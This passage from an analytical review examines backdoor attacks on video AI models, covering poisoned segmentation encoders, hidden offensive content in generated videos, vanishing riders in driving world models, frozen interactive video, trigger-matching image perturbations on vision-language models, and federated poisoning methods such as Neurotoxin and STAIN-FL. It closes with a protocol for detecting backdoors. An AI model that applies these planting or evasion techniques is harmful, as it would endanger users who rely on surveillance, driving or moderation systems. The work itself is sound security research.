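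BadVSFM gave the attacker more control than the standard attacks did. The standard attacks only mixed poisoned frames into ordinary training, where they made up 5% of the data. BadVSFM also changed the training objective to average triggered and clean frames separately, so the triggered frames count as much as all the clean frames together. A fairer comparison would give the poisoned frames in the standard attacks the same extra weight.

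But extra weight alone would probably not be enough. When the researchers ran only the second stage, which uses the same weighting but does not change the encoder, a patch trigger succeeded 3.9% of the time with clicks, compared with 94.4% when they ran only the first stage. The backdoor therefore lies mainly in the encoder, and a developer who trained a new decoder for that encoder might inherit the backdoor.

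Zhang and colleagues say BadVSFM largely preserves normal performance, but they mostly compare it with other backdoored models. Without the trigger, its outline quality was 22% lower than the untampered model's with click prompts and 20% lower with box prompts. On LVOS, a larger dataset of longer videos, the losses were at most about 10%.

The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. In another test, the model had to draw a circle in the middle of the frame, and the paper reports an ASR of 42.0% with clicks. That figure is the average overlap between the model's outline and the circle, not a share of frames, so it does not show that drawing the circle worked less than half as often as erasing the object.

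Everyday objects also worked as triggers. A leaf, a traffic cone or a baseball edited into the lower left of each frame gave success rates of 91% to 94% with clicks. The attack withstood changes in lighting, compression and blur, but it weakened when something hid most of the trigger or the trigger became very small, as it might on a distant surveillance camera. The main tests put the trigger in every frame, so they do not show how well a brief appearance would work.

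None of the five defences tested helped much. STRIP and Spectral Signatures look for suspicious inputs or training examples. The others were fine-tuning on clean data, pruning parts of the network, and PGBD, which adjusts the network's internal features. With clicks, the patch trigger succeeded 93.0% of the time when no defence was used and between 91.5% and 98.2% of the time when one was.

Some of these results are hard to interpret. After the STRIP defence, for instance, the model's average overlap with the true outline on clean videos rose from 0.556 to 0.834, well above the untampered model's 0.642. The paper does not explain this. The untampered model may have been a poor baseline, which would make the quality losses in the table uncertain too.

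Prompting with a full outline instead of a click reduced the attack's success more than any defence did, lowering the patch trigger's success rate from 93.0% to 48.3%. However, the attack still succeeded 88.6% of the time with full outlines on BioSAM2, a version for biomedical video.

### Hiding content in generated videos

A text-to-video prompt such as "a man loading strawberries into a car" leaves most of the scene unspecified, including the background, the lighting and how both change. *BadVideo* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that hides content in these unspecified details. The user hires the attacker to fine-tune a model and checks only its general quality before using it. When a prompt contains a marker chosen by the attacker, the video still broadly follows the prompt but also contains something offensive or disturbing.

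The researchers tried three ways of spreading this content over time. In the first, half of an offensive word appears early in the video and the other half appears later. In the second, a background object such as a billboard gradually changes into an insult. In the third, the whole scene slowly becomes unsettling. A filter that checks frames one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

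To make each poisoned training video, the attacker has a language model describe an opening and a closing frame, generates both as images, and has a video model generate the frames in between. The researchers added the hidden content to 200 of 1,000 training videos. They put the cost of the attack at $6.33, which covers only the computing time for generating the 200 videos and excludes fine-tuning.

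Volunteers watched 100 generated videos and judged whether each contained the hidden content. The table also gives the share of videos that still showed what the prompt asked for, according to a vision-language model.

| Hidden content | LaVie: ASR | LaVie: prompt followed | Open-Sora: ASR | Open-Sora: prompt followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean fine-tuning) | 0% | 78.5% | 0% | 89.6% |
| Word split over time | 92.3% | 74.2% | 79.5% | 72.6% |
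| Changing background object | 91.6% | 72.8% | 83.3% | 71.0% |
| Changing mood | 90.2% | 76.4% | 93.5% | 74.9% |

On Open-Sora, the hidden content reduced the share of videos that followed the prompt by 15 to 19 percentage points. The user's quality check would not reveal this drop, however, because it happens only when the prompt contains the marker.

Fine-tuning on clean data equal in size to 10% of the original set left the attack success rate above 80%. Randomly altering the prompt stopped the backdoor only when the changes were so large that the video no longer showed what the user wanted.

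Checking the finished videos worked somewhat better. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, detected 12% of the backdoored videos without special instructions and 52% when told that harmful content might unfold over time. With that instruction, the detection rate rose from 2% with one frame to 25% with eight and 52% with sixteen. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for this test, so it is unclear how useful the 52% rate would be. Two specialised moderation models detected nothing. In another check, a model looked for anything in the frames that the prompt had not mentioned. It flagged 18% of the backdoored videos but 22% of the clean ones, so it was no better than guessing.

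The results also suggest that hidden content is much easier to find when an evaluator suspects a particular kind. Wang and colleagues measured the ASR by asking a model whether the attacker's content was present, and the model detected it in 80.5% to 96.4% of videos, whereas a general filter misses about half or more.

### Predicting an empty road

In *BadDreamer*, an oncoming rider dressed in yellow is both the trigger and the object that disappears. The attacker edits the rider into the first four frames of eight-frame clips and leaves the last four unchanged. A world model trained on these clips predicts that such a rider will vanish. The attacker changes no driving instructions and needs no control over training, so this attack assumes the weakest attacker in the first table.

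Every poisoned clip ends with real, unedited footage, so its last four frames look normal. But the rider vanishes abruptly between the fourth and fifth frames, and a reviewer who watched the clip in order could notice.

The unsafe actions reported earlier are the last in a chain of steps, which the table shows separately for a model with 5% of its training clips poisoned. The table's last two columns come from a looser test that includes clips where the rider appears in only some of the four input frames.

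| Outcome | Rider in all four frames, untampered | Rider in all four frames, poisoned | Looser test, untampered | Looser test, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider missing from the prediction | 18.8% | 92.5% | 11.3% | 78.4% |
| Unsafe action | 17.5% | 90.3% | 8.7% | 75.3% |
| Both in the same clip | 12.5% | 86.2% | 5.7% | 64.8% |

The last row is the best measure of the attack because it excludes clips in which the car would have driven on for an unrelated reason, even though the world model correctly predicted the rider.

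*BadDreamer* takes the higher success rates with the rider in all four frames as evidence that the backdoor responds to a rider who stays in view, and not just to a single frame. This evidence is weaker than it looks. For the first outcome, the poisoned model's rate is 14 percentage points higher in the four-frame test, but the untampered model also loses the rider more often in that test. Subtracting the untampered model's rate from each figure reduces the difference to less than 7 points (73.7 versus 67.1).

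Directly comparing two triggered frames with four would settle the question. The paper describes such a test, with the rider in all four input frames or only the last two, but gives only example pictures and no success rates. The number of clips used for the main results is also unclear. The paper lists 28 validation clips for the model with 5% poisoning, but no whole number of clips out of 28 gives 92.5%.

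Objects similar to the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor. The model dropped a rider in blue from its prediction in 34.2% of cases, and a yellow bicycle activated the same behaviour in 39.9%. The paper does not report how often an untampered model makes these mistakes, so it is unclear how many of them the backdoor caused. An evaluator who tried riders in several colours might still notice a problem without knowing the exact trigger.

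Ordinary quality checks would not have revealed the attack. On clean clips, the poisoned model's predictions were slightly closer to real footage than the untampered model's, and its planned routes were also slightly closer to the real ones. The researchers tested no defences. One possible defence is to compare each prediction with the frames that arrive moments later, which would make it easy to flag a rider who repeatedly vanishes from the prediction but is still on the road. A separate detector would also still find the rider in the current frame.

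The experiment scored planned routes against recorded footage. It did not let the system drive, so the success rates are not collision rates.

### Freezing an interactive video

In interactive video generation, the user steers a camera through a scene while the model generates the view. *BadAction* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) planted a backdoor in Astra, a model of this kind. The trigger is a sequence of four camera movements: straight ahead, a left turn, straight ahead and a right turn. After this sequence, the video freezes and stops responding to commands. The attacker prepares the data, fine-tunes the model and uploads it for others to download.

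A frozen video has no wrong label or forbidden content to count, so the researchers measured how much the picture changes after the trigger:

$$D=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{t=2}^{K}\big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(f_{t-1},f_t)\big)$$

The $f_t$ are $K$ frames after the trigger, and SSIM is a standard measure of how similar two pictures are, with 1 meaning identical. They counted the attack as successful if $D$ was at most 0.27, the lowest value among 100 videos without the trigger. The ASR was 91.0% by this measure. Ten volunteers who watched the videos put it at 89.6%, so the formula seems to match viewers' judgment.

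The researchers also adapted several standard attacks to the same model. The best trigger in the opening picture had an ASR of 69.4%, and a trigger word in the text prompt had one of 29.7%. Triggers that combined camera movements with a picture, a word or both succeeded 80% to 85% of the time. Standard image triggers had a considerable effect on this model, unlike in the segmentation experiment.

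The claim that the model works normally without the trigger is doubtful. Its Fréchet Video Distance, which measures how far generated videos differ from real ones (lower is better), rose from 345.7 to 759.1. Wu and colleagues note that other backdoored models scored about the same or worse. They do not state whether the untampered model went through the same fine-tuning, so part of the damage may come from fine-tuning on a small dataset rather than from the poison. Either way, a user who compared the downloaded model with the original would probably notice a difference.

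The attack also poisoned 37.5% of the training examples, far more than most attacks do. The researchers tested only rates between 30% and 40%, so the study does not show how well the attack would work if someone slipped a few poisoned clips into another developer's data.

Two existing detectors, T2IShield and UFID, did poorly, perhaps because neither examines the camera commands. T2IShield caught 50% of the triggered inputs, although it caught at least 90% of those with a trigger in the picture. UFID caught 18%, and against the combined triggers it flagged more harmless inputs than triggered ones. A simple runtime check could do better, because a picture that stays still while the user keeps moving the camera is plainly a fault.

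The trigger resembles something a user might do anyway. The study does not report whether slightly different turns also freeze the video. If they do, users would activate the backdoor by accident, making it easier to discover but also more disruptive.

### Video-language models

A video-language model answers questions about a video or summarises it in words. No published study seems to have planted a backdoor in such a model by poisoning its video training data. The risk can only be estimated from models that combine text with still images, so any conclusions about video are inferences.

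Image-language models are often easier to attack through text than through pictures. In the *BackdoorVLM* tests described earlier, a text trigger almost always worked, while a patch on the picture mostly failed. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer a likely reason in *Under the Skin*. Developers usually freeze the large vision encoder and train only the much smaller parts that connect it to the language model, so poisoned pictures can change less of the model. Many video-language models use similar image encoders, and if developers freeze those too, a simple visual trigger may also be hard to plant in these models.

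*Under the Skin* also shows that an attacker may not need to poison any pictures. The researchers started with models that already had a backdoor triggered by a word. An image-language model turns both words and pictures into lists of numbers of the same kind, and the language model processes them together. The attacker can therefore search for a small change $\delta$ to a picture $x$ that makes part of the picture look like the trigger word to the language model:

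$$\big(E(x+\delta)\big)_i=\tau$$

$E$ is the vision encoder together with the layers that connect it to the language model, $\tau$ is the trigger word's embedding, and $i$ is any position in the encoder's output. The altered image then activates the backdoor, even though the user's question does not contain the trigger word and nobody poisoned the model's image data.

This attacker needs the model's weights and must already know the trigger word. The altered picture is a hybrid of an adversarial example and a backdoor trigger. On Gemma-3 with 4 billion parameters, the picture raised the attack's success rate by up to 330%. If this is a relative increase, the word alone can have worked at most about 23% of the time in that case, so the increase is large partly because the initial success rate was low.

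*Under the Skin* tested only text and still images, but the same attack might work on video, because video-language models also convert frames into the form that their language model uses for words. If so, checking only the video training data would not be enough, since a backdoor planted through text could respond to a frame. However, the attack would also require the model to sample the altered frame, and the change would have to survive video compression and the averaging that many models use to shorten their input.

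Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) show in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* that the sampling problem is severe in these models. Without tampering with the models or their training data, they inserted violent, criminal or pornographic clips into ordinary videos and checked whether the five models they tested mentioned the clips. A model that takes 16 evenly spaced frames from a two-minute video leaves gaps of eight seconds, so a four-second clip can fit between two sampled frames.

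| How the harmful clip appears | Share of videos in which the model did not mention it, average for each model |
|---|---|
| Fills the screen for four seconds | 93–100% |
| Plays in a small corner window throughout | 71–99% |
| Lies half-transparent over the whole video | 76–100% |

Sampling cannot explain all of these failures. With one frame sampled every eight seconds, a four-second clip placed at random should contain a sampled frame about half the time, yet the models almost never mentioned it. They also missed most of the clips that were present in every frame. Cao and colleagues found that one model's vision encoder recognised harmful videos better by itself than the complete model did, so some of the information seems to get lost between the encoder and the written answer.

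These omissions make one kind of backdoor very hard to measure. Suppose an attacker wants a model to leave violence out of its summaries whenever a trigger is present. If the untampered model already misses 95% of violent clips, the backdoor can raise that rate by at most 5 percentage points. An evaluator would have to test with clips that the untampered model reliably reports, such as longer ones that fill the screen.

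## What a compromised participant can do in federated surveillance

In most of the attacks on trackers, segmentation models and video generators, the attacker runs the whole training process. Nobody has that much control in federated surveillance. A dishonest agency can train on whatever it likes and send the server any update, but the server averages this update with those of the honest agencies, and their later training may undo the damage. How much harm one participant can do depends largely on its weight in the average and on how long its changes last.

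### Why agencies train together

Agencies often cannot pool their footage. *Collaborative Learning of Anomalies with Privacy (CLAP) for Unsupervised Video Anomaly Detection* (Al-lahham, Zaheer and colleagues, 2024) mentions a police department that will not share street footage because of the public's privacy concerns, and a daycare centre that would need every parent's consent. *Federated Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection with Multimodal Prompt* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds a transport department that withholds accident footage to protect the people involved, and police recordings that are too violent to circulate.

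Joint training makes a large difference to accuracy. The table gives the AUC that Al-lahham and colleagues report for their method on UCF-Crime, with no labels and with one label per video.

| Training | No labels | One label per video |
|---|---|---|
| Each participant alone | 63.9% | 67.5% |
| Participants jointly | 78.0% | 83.2% |
| All footage in one place | 80.9% | 85.5% |

Joint training recovers more than four-fifths of the accuracy that participants lose by training alone. An agency that leaves a joint project because it distrusts another member therefore gives up that recovered accuracy.

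In the version without labels, each participant calculates two statistics from the features of every video, sorts its videos into "normal" and "anomalous" groups, and trains on this guess. The server combines the models by FedAvg, and the participants later use the shared model's scores to correct their guesses. This saves annotation work, but an auditor has no human labels to compare with the footage. The participants also share some information about their groups when they decide which segments are anomalous, so a participant that reported false information might distort all the others' labels.

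Wang and colleagues use one label per video, and each client holds the labels for its own footage. Every client has a frozen copy of CLIP and trains only two small modules, one that relates frames over time and one that generates text prompts for CLIP. The server receives the weights of these modules and averages them in proportion to the number of videos each client holds. The method's AUC on UCF-Crime was 84.1% when videos were split among clients at random, and it stayed similar when clients held different kinds of anomaly (85.1%) or different kinds of scene (84.0%).

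*FedVAD* (2024) describes a more active server, which groups clients with similar footage and uses public videos to train a second model that helps update the shared one. A dishonest client cannot relabel those public videos, which might limit its influence, but the system is designed for accuracy rather than security.

### What the server receives

Suppose the transport authority in the earlier example relabels 30 videos of low-light assaults as normal. The server receives the same number of weights as in any other round, with slightly different values. These weights do not show which videos the authority used or how it labelled them.

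The server could compare the authority's update with the other three, but honest agencies with unusual footage also send unusual updates. This is a main reason malicious updates are hard to recognise, according to Nguyen and colleagues and to Wan, Qu and colleagues (2023) in *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning*.

Some systems use secure aggregation, in which clients encrypt their updates so that the server learns only their sum. This prevents the server from working out details of anyone's private data, but Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neurotoxin* that it also rules out every defence that inspects updates one by one. Four agencies that trust the server could do without secure aggregation, but the server might then learn something about their footage.

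The server could still notice that the combined model misses too many low-light assaults if it tallied results on its dark test videos separately, but this would not show which client was responsible.

Wan and colleagues warn that participants who send updates over a shared radio network can overhear one another, so an attacker may be able to see more than the server can. A dishonest participant could then design an update that resembles the honest ones. The danger is much greater for cameras that train on the device and transmit wirelessly than for four agencies with encrypted connections. As of 2023, Wan and colleagues knew of no widely reported real attack of this kind on wireless federated learning.

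### The weight of one client

In the experiment by Kaur and colleagues, the attacker controlled the largest of the four clients, which held 582 of the 1,520 videos. That client had 38% of the total weight if the server weighted updates by number of videos, and 25% if it weighted all clients equally. The paper does not state which rule the server used.

The attacker also multiplied its update by 1.5 before sending it. Under weighting by size, this raises its effective weight to 57%, compared with 62% for the three honest clients together. Under equal weighting, the figures are 37.5% and 75%.

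Attackers in most other federated experiments have far less influence. Zhang and colleagues simulated systems with 1,000 to 8,000 devices, such as phones that jointly train a keyboard's word predictions. The server usually picked ten devices per round, so one compromised device had a tenth of the weight in rounds when it was picked and none in the others. Results from such systems may therefore understate what one of four agencies could do.

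Kaur and colleagues did not test an attack by their smallest client, which held 10% of the videos, so their results don't show that small agencies pose little risk. A small client could also overstate its size, which is why Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) give all clients equal weight in their tests in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*.

### Why backdoors fade, and how attackers slow this down

After an attacker stops sending poisoned updates, honest clients keep training the model on their own data, which may change weights that the backdoor depends on. In the simplest case, the backdoor requires a single weight to be high, and it disappears as soon as honest training lowers it.

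But honest training does not change all weights equally. Zhang and colleagues build on the observation that a small share of the weights accounts for most of the change in each round. Their attack, Neurotoxin, leaves those weights alone and puts the backdoor in the others. The attacker cannot see the next round's honest updates, so it uses the last change in the global model as a guide. This example, with invented numbers, has only four weights:

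| | Weight A | Weight B | Weight C | Weight D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last change in the global model | +0.40 | +0.01 | −0.30 | −0.02 |
| Change that would plant the backdoor | −0.20 | +0.15 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Change the attacker sends | 0 | +0.15 | 0 | +0.25 |

If honest clients continue to adjust mainly A and C, the attacker's changes to B and D will survive for a while. But B and D then have to produce the whole backdoor on their own. Zhang and colleagues found that the method worked best when it excluded only a small share of the weights, because excluding more made the backdoor too hard to plant.

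On a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts, the success rate of an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% after 11 rounds of honest training, compared with 67 rounds for one planted with Neurotoxin. Neurotoxin also made backdoors last longer on three image datasets, and in most tests they lasted two to five times as long as ordinary ones.

Ordinary backdoors also lasted longer when their triggers were unusual phrases rather than common ones, because honest clients' data contained few examples that would correct the backdoor. Low light is common in surveillance footage, so an attacker who uses it as a trigger should expect honest training to erase the backdoor quickly, unless the other agencies in the group have hardly any anomalies filmed in low light. Kaur and colleagues report how many normal and anomalous videos each client had, but not how many were dark.

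Choe, Park and colleagues (2024), in *SDBA*, restrict the attack further, to the few layers where a backdoor is easiest to plant. They tested only language models. On a recurrent network, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 3% for 36 rounds with an ordinary attack, 118 with Neurotoxin and 166 with SDBA. These rounds are counted from the end of the attack, according to the paper's text. The paper's formula counts them from the start, which is inconsistent with a figure of 36 because the attack lasted 100 rounds.

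Their results on GPT-2, a larger language model, raise doubts about the explanation. Even an ordinary backdoor kept a success rate above 50% for 355 rounds, compared with 391 for Neurotoxin and 565 for SDBA. SDBA also worked best on GPT-2 when it relied only on the choice of layer and did not avoid frequently changed weights. Choe and colleagues suggest that a backdoor is harder to overwrite in a model with so many weights. If so, how long a backdoor lasts depends at least as much on the model as on the attacker's technique. Many anomaly detectors train only a small network on frozen features, so the GPT-2 results are a poor guide to how long a backdoor would last in them.

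In another approach, by Wen and colleagues, the attacker simulates several rounds of honest training on its own clean data and chooses the update that would best survive them. In one test, the attacker contributed 100 of 20,000 updates, all within the first 500 rounds. At the end of training, the backdoor still worked 60% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary attack.

The simulation's accuracy depends on the attacker's data. In a test on CIFAR-10 images, the method raised the average success rate after the last attack by 6.8 percentage points when all clients had similar data, but by only 4.3 points when their data differed. A transport authority with footage of road accidents might poorly predict how a housing agency's footage will change the model.

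### The STAIN-FL experiment

Kaur and colleagues presented STAIN-FL, the only attack on federated training described here that targets video, at a workshop in August 2026. They reserved 380 UCF-Crime videos, half of them anomalous, as the server's test set, and divided the rest among four clients so that each had the kinds of incident it would naturally record. All four clients took part in every training round.

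In an attack round, the compromised client relabels its low-light anomalies as normal and trains on them together with its other videos. It then sends the update

$$\Delta w^{*}=s\,(M\odot\Delta w)$$

where $\Delta w$ is the change produced by this training, $M$ is 1 for the least-changed weights and 0 for all others, and $s$ is the factor of 1.5 mentioned above. The attack uses Neurotoxin's idea in a much stricter form. Neurotoxin works best when it excludes only a small share of the weights, whereas STAIN-FL changes only 5% to 25% of them.

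Training ran for 1,000 rounds, and the attack began in round 50. The researchers compared continuous attacks with sparse ones, in which the client sends poisoned updates only occasionally. They tested both patterns with FedAvg and FedProx at five shares of weights, and ran each of the 20 configurations five times. The table gives averages over the five shares.

| Attack | Server's method | Mean fall in clean accuracy during attack | Peak ASR |
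|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | FedAvg | 1.66 points | 56.7% |
| Sparse | FedProx | 1.03 points | 54.2% |
| Continuous | FedAvg | 7.51 points | 77.1% |
| Continuous | FedProx | 4.23 points | 72.6% |

At its peak, even a sparse attack by a single participant made the shared model miss more than half of the low-light anomalies. Sparse attacks stayed below the researchers' 5-point threshold for stealth in every configuration. Continuous attacks exceeded it in every configuration under FedAvg, and under FedProx when the attacker changed a larger share of the weights.

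The sparse attacks may be even more selective than they appear in the table. Kaur and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole test set, which presumably includes low-light anomalies. A fall of 1.66 points corresponds to about six of the 380 videos, and all six could be low-light anomalies that the model missed only after the attack. In that case, the attack did not measurably reduce accuracy on the other videos.

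Kaur and colleagues credit FedProx with reducing the damage, because its penalty keeps each client's weights close to the global model. But an attacker who controls a client's training could leave out the penalty and send the same update as under FedAvg. The lower figures for FedProx therefore do not make it a dependable defence.

Chance inflates the peak ASR because it is the highest value in a series that fluctuates from round to round. If the test set had about 30 low-light anomalies, for example, a single video would change the ASR by more than 3 points. Operators will also use the model from only one round, and that round is unlikely to be the peak.

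Every configuration restricted the attack to rarely changed weights, so the results do not show whether simple relabelling would have worked as well. After sparse attacks under FedAvg, the ASR was at least 25% in 382 rounds when the attacker changed 5% of the weights and in 293 rounds when it changed 25%. Under FedProx, the number of rounds fell similarly, from 358 to 273. This fits the idea that a backdoor lasts longer in weights that other participants rarely change, but continuous attacks showed no such trend across the five shares of weights under either method.

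### How long did the backdoor last?

The paper's most striking claim is that, after sparse attacks under FedAvg, the backdoor remained above 25% ASR for an average of 336 rounds. That figure counts every round with an ASR of at least 25%, whether or not the rounds were consecutive.

The difference matters when the ASR fluctuates. Suppose it takes these invented values in the eight rounds after an attack:

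| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 52% | 34% | 24% | 27% | 23% | 26% | 22% | 21% |

The backdoor's lifespan could be reported as two, four or six rounds. The ASR first falls below 25% in round 3, is above 25% in four rounds altogether, and stays below 25% only after round 6. Zhang and colleagues' definition is ambiguous in the same way. They describe lifespan in words as the first round below the threshold, but their formula gives the last round above it.

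Kaur and colleagues report both a tally and the time the ASR took to settle below each threshold. The next table averages their figures over the five shares of weights.

| Rounds after the attack | Sparse, FedAvg | Continuous, FedAvg | Sparse, FedProx | Continuous, FedProx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ASR of at least 50% | 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| With ASR of at least 40% | 15 | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| With ASR of at least 30% | 137 | 121 | 145 | 149 |
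| With ASR of at least 25% | 336 | 301 | 308 | 316 |
| Until ASR settled below 25% | 120 | 82 | 119 | 136 |
| Until ASR settled below 20% | 234* | 336* | 545 | 470 |

\* Average of four configurations. The fifth never settled below 20%.

The backdoor weakened almost immediately after a sparse attack. The attack success rate (ASR) was at least 50% in only one to three rounds, depending on the configuration, and at least 40% in 13 to 24. The effect that lasted for hundreds of rounds was much weaker.

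The two measures also contradict each other. If the ASR stays below 25% from round 120 onwards, it cannot be above 25% in 336 rounds. The number of rounds above 25% exceeds the settling time in all 20 configurations, so the two measures must come from different data. The settling times may come from a smoothed or averaged curve and the tallies from individual rounds, but the paper does not explain this. Without an explanation, 120 rounds is the safer figure for how long the average effect lasted.

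Kaur and colleagues conclude that sparse attacks are especially durable, but the table does not support this as a general rule. Under FedProx, sparse attacks settled below 25% sooner than continuous ones and had a slightly lower tally. Under FedAvg, sparse attacks took longer to settle on average (120 rounds versus 82), but the whole difference comes from the configuration in which the attacker changed only 5% of the weights. There, the sparse attack took 250 rounds and the continuous one 53. Without that configuration, the averages are 88 rounds for sparse attacks and 89 for continuous ones.

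At the 20% threshold the order reverses, and continuous attacks last longer under FedAvg while sparse attacks last longer under FedProx. If sparse attacks had a real advantage in how long they last, it should not depend so heavily on the threshold. There is much stronger evidence that sparse attacks affect clean accuracy less.

### Backdoor or ordinary misses in the dark?

The paper's text gives no base miss rate for low-light anomalies, so it is unclear how much of the ASR comes from the attack. Even if an untampered model missed 20% of low-light anomalies, a continuous attack under FedAvg would still add 57 percentage points at its peak. But a residual ASR of 20% to 25% could come entirely from ordinary errors.

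The tally of 336 rounds could be misleading, because a rough calculation gives a similar number for a model with no backdoor. The calculation assumes that the model misses 23% of low-light anomalies on average, and that its miss rate varies between rounds along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6.1 points, the figure the paper reports for the period after sparse attacks under FedAvg. The miss rate would then exceed 25% in about 37% of rounds, or about 340 of the 919 rounds the paper mentions after the attack. With an average miss rate of 20%, the tally would still be about 190.

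Other results suggest that ordinary errors make up much of the remainder. The four average tallies at the 25% threshold range only from 301 to 336, although the peaks range from 54% to 77%. If the tallies mostly measured surviving backdoors, the stronger attacks should have clearly higher tallies. Kaur and colleagues also found that the size of the fluctuations after the attack depended on whether the server used FedAvg or FedProx, and hardly on the attack itself.

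But ordinary errors cannot explain everything. Under the same assumptions, a miss rate that averages 23% would reach 40% in only two or three of 919 rounds, but the tallies were 13 or more. The ASR settled below 20% in 18 of the 20 configurations, which suggests that the ordinary miss rate is no higher than 20%, at least in the data behind the settling times. Most likely, a real backdoor faded over some tens of rounds, perhaps a hundred or more, and left a small effect that cannot be distinguished from ordinary error using the paper's tables.

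The researchers could probably settle this easily by counting, for comparison, the rounds in which a model trained without an attack missed at least 25% of the low-light anomalies. They have presumably trained such a model, since they report how much its clean accuracy fluctuates.

### From the experiment to a real group of agencies

The study names low light, indoor scenes and crowds as natural triggers, but its experiments used only low light. A backdoor with an indoor trigger might last much longer than a low-light one if only one agency has indoor cameras, because the others would have no footage to correct it. It would then mostly harm the agency that planted it, unless the others later installed indoor cameras.

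The experiments also did not include robust aggregation rules. The masked update is an obvious candidate for some of these rules to filter out, because it changes weights that the other clients barely change. It is unclear whether a server would detect it, especially with only four clients whose honest updates already differ.

How long a backdoor lasts after poisoning stops matters most when the attacker loses access. This is usually the case for a compromised phone, which the server may never pick again, and for a dishonest employee whom an agency dismisses. But an agency that is itself dishonest takes part in every round, so it can poison another update whenever it sees that the backdoor has weakened. This threat is better measured by the ASR that an attacker can maintain without a noticeable loss of accuracy. The experiments with sparse attacks come closest to measuring this. The paper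 plots their ASR round by round, but its tables give only the peaks during the attack phase, not the average.

The backdoor also fades only if training continues. Al-lahham and colleagues plot their joint training over only about eight rounds, whereas STAIN-FL ran for 1,000. These numbers are not directly comparable because the two systems differ in how much each client trains per round, but some groups may finish training quickly. If the four operators stopped soon after a poisoned round and installed the resulting model, no further honest updates would erase the backdoor, and it would remain at full strength until they retrained or replaced the model.

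## Testing a video model for a backdoor

Before the four operators install a shared model, they can test whether somebody has taught it to miss assaults in the dark. The test compares the suspect model with a reference model that the suspected attacker could not have tampered with. It has five steps:

1. Write the threat statement, including the suspected trigger and the smallest rise in missed events that would matter.
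2. Train the reference model on trusted data.
3. Plant known backdoors in spare copies of the model and check that the test finds them.
4. Run both models on new footage, with the same compression, frame sampling and cropping as in daily use.
5. Report the results separately for each scene condition, and count events as well as frames.

Evaluators have to define terms such as "low light" before they see the results, for example as an average brightness below 50 on the 0–255 scale. An evaluator who chose the limit afterwards could try 40, 50 and 60 and report whichever made the model look best or worst.

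### Estimating the base miss rate

The reference model should differ from the suspect model only in the possible tampering. The easiest way to get one is to leave the suspected agency's videos out of training, but this can hide an attack. In the experiment by Kaur and colleagues, the compromised client held 300 of the clients' 760 anomalous videos. A reference model trained without those videos would probably miss more anomalies because it had fewer examples to learn from, which would make the suspect model look better by comparison. A better reference model is trained on all the footage after outside reviewers relabel the suspected agency's videos. Relabelling corrects false labels but not altered footage or features.

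Comparing the suspect model with a reference model also cannot reveal a backdoor in a component that both share. If both use the same tampered feature extractor, they may miss the same assaults, and the difference between them will be close to zero. To test the extractor's supplier, the operators need a reference model built on a different extractor.

*BackdoorVLM* compares its backdoored models with a badly matched reference. The reference, an untampered version of LLaVA-1.5, apparently had not gone through the same fine-tuning, since it scored 106 on a captioning test and the backdoored versions scored about 126. In the test of harmful requests, the reference complied with 35.6% of them, and a version with a patch backdoor complied with 32.3% when the patch was present. This difference does not show that the backdoor made the model safer, because the fine-tuning may have changed how often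 the model refuses, regardless of the patch. A fair reference would have been fine-tuned the same way on clean data.

One reference model is not enough, because two clean training runs on the same data can produce models that miss different numbers of events. If the operators train five reference models that differ only in their random starting weights, a clean suspect model still has a one in six chance of missing the most events of the six. With 19 reference models, the chance falls to one in 20. Training 19 is realistic for detectors with a frozen extractor, since each run trains only a small scoring network.

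A customer who buys a finished model may have no training data for building a reference model. They can compare the purchased model with another supplier's, but the two will differ in many ways unrelated to a backdoor. Only a very large gap between their results in one condition, with similar results in all the others, would be useful evidence of a backdoor.

### Planting backdoors on purpose

If the test finds nothing, either the model is clean or the test is too weak. To tell these apart, the evaluator plants backdoors in copies of the model and runs the whole test on them. Kaur and colleagues published their code and settings, which gives evaluators of federated detectors a starting point.

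The planted backdoors should match the threat statement and vary in strength. For the transport authority, an evaluator might relabel 5, 15 or 30 low-light assaults and record the smallest number the test detects. A test that finds only the strongest version can rule out only attacks of that strength. The evaluator should also run the test on some of the untampered reference models to see how often it raises a false alarm.

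Trying a test on a few planted backdoors supports only modest claims about how well it works. If the test finds ten out of ten, its true detection rate could still be as low as 69% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). Testers also need to keep the backdoored copies of the model well away from the system in use, so that nobody installs one by mistake.

### New cameras and the real processing chain

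The test footage should come from cameras and scenes that are not in the training data. A detector can learn the background of a particular street and do well there without learning much about assaults. Kaur and colleagues do not mention separating training cameras from test cameras when they describe their test set. A test that uses only new cameras could miss a backdoor that depends on a particular place, such as the entrance to one housing block, so a second test set should contain new recordings from the training cameras. The evaluator should report the results for the two sets separately.

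The videos then have to go through all the same steps as footage in daily use, in the same order. If an evaluator adds a trigger, it has to go into the raw video, before compression and frame sampling. Hammoud and colleagues added theirs after sampling, which overstates how often a brief trigger would work in practice.

Some systems pick frames at random, so the same video can give different results from run to run. An evaluator can run each of 40 videos ten times and average the scores, but the sample size is still 40, not 400. The repeated runs show how much the scores vary with the choice of frames, but they add no new scenes.

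### Measures beyond the attack success rate

These five measures fill most of the gaps that the attack success rate (ASR) leaves:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Rise over the base miss rate | Suspect model's miss rate minus the reference model's, on the same trigger-condition videos |
| Missed events at a fixed false-alarm rate | Set each model's threshold so that both raise alarms on the same share of normal videos, then count the events each misses |
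| Trigger frames needed | Shortest trigger in the raw video that produces half of the full rise |
| Survival of processing | Rise after re-encoding or a frame-rate change, divided by the rise before it |
| Persistence | Rounds from the last poisoned update until the rise, averaged over ten rounds, stays below a stated limit |

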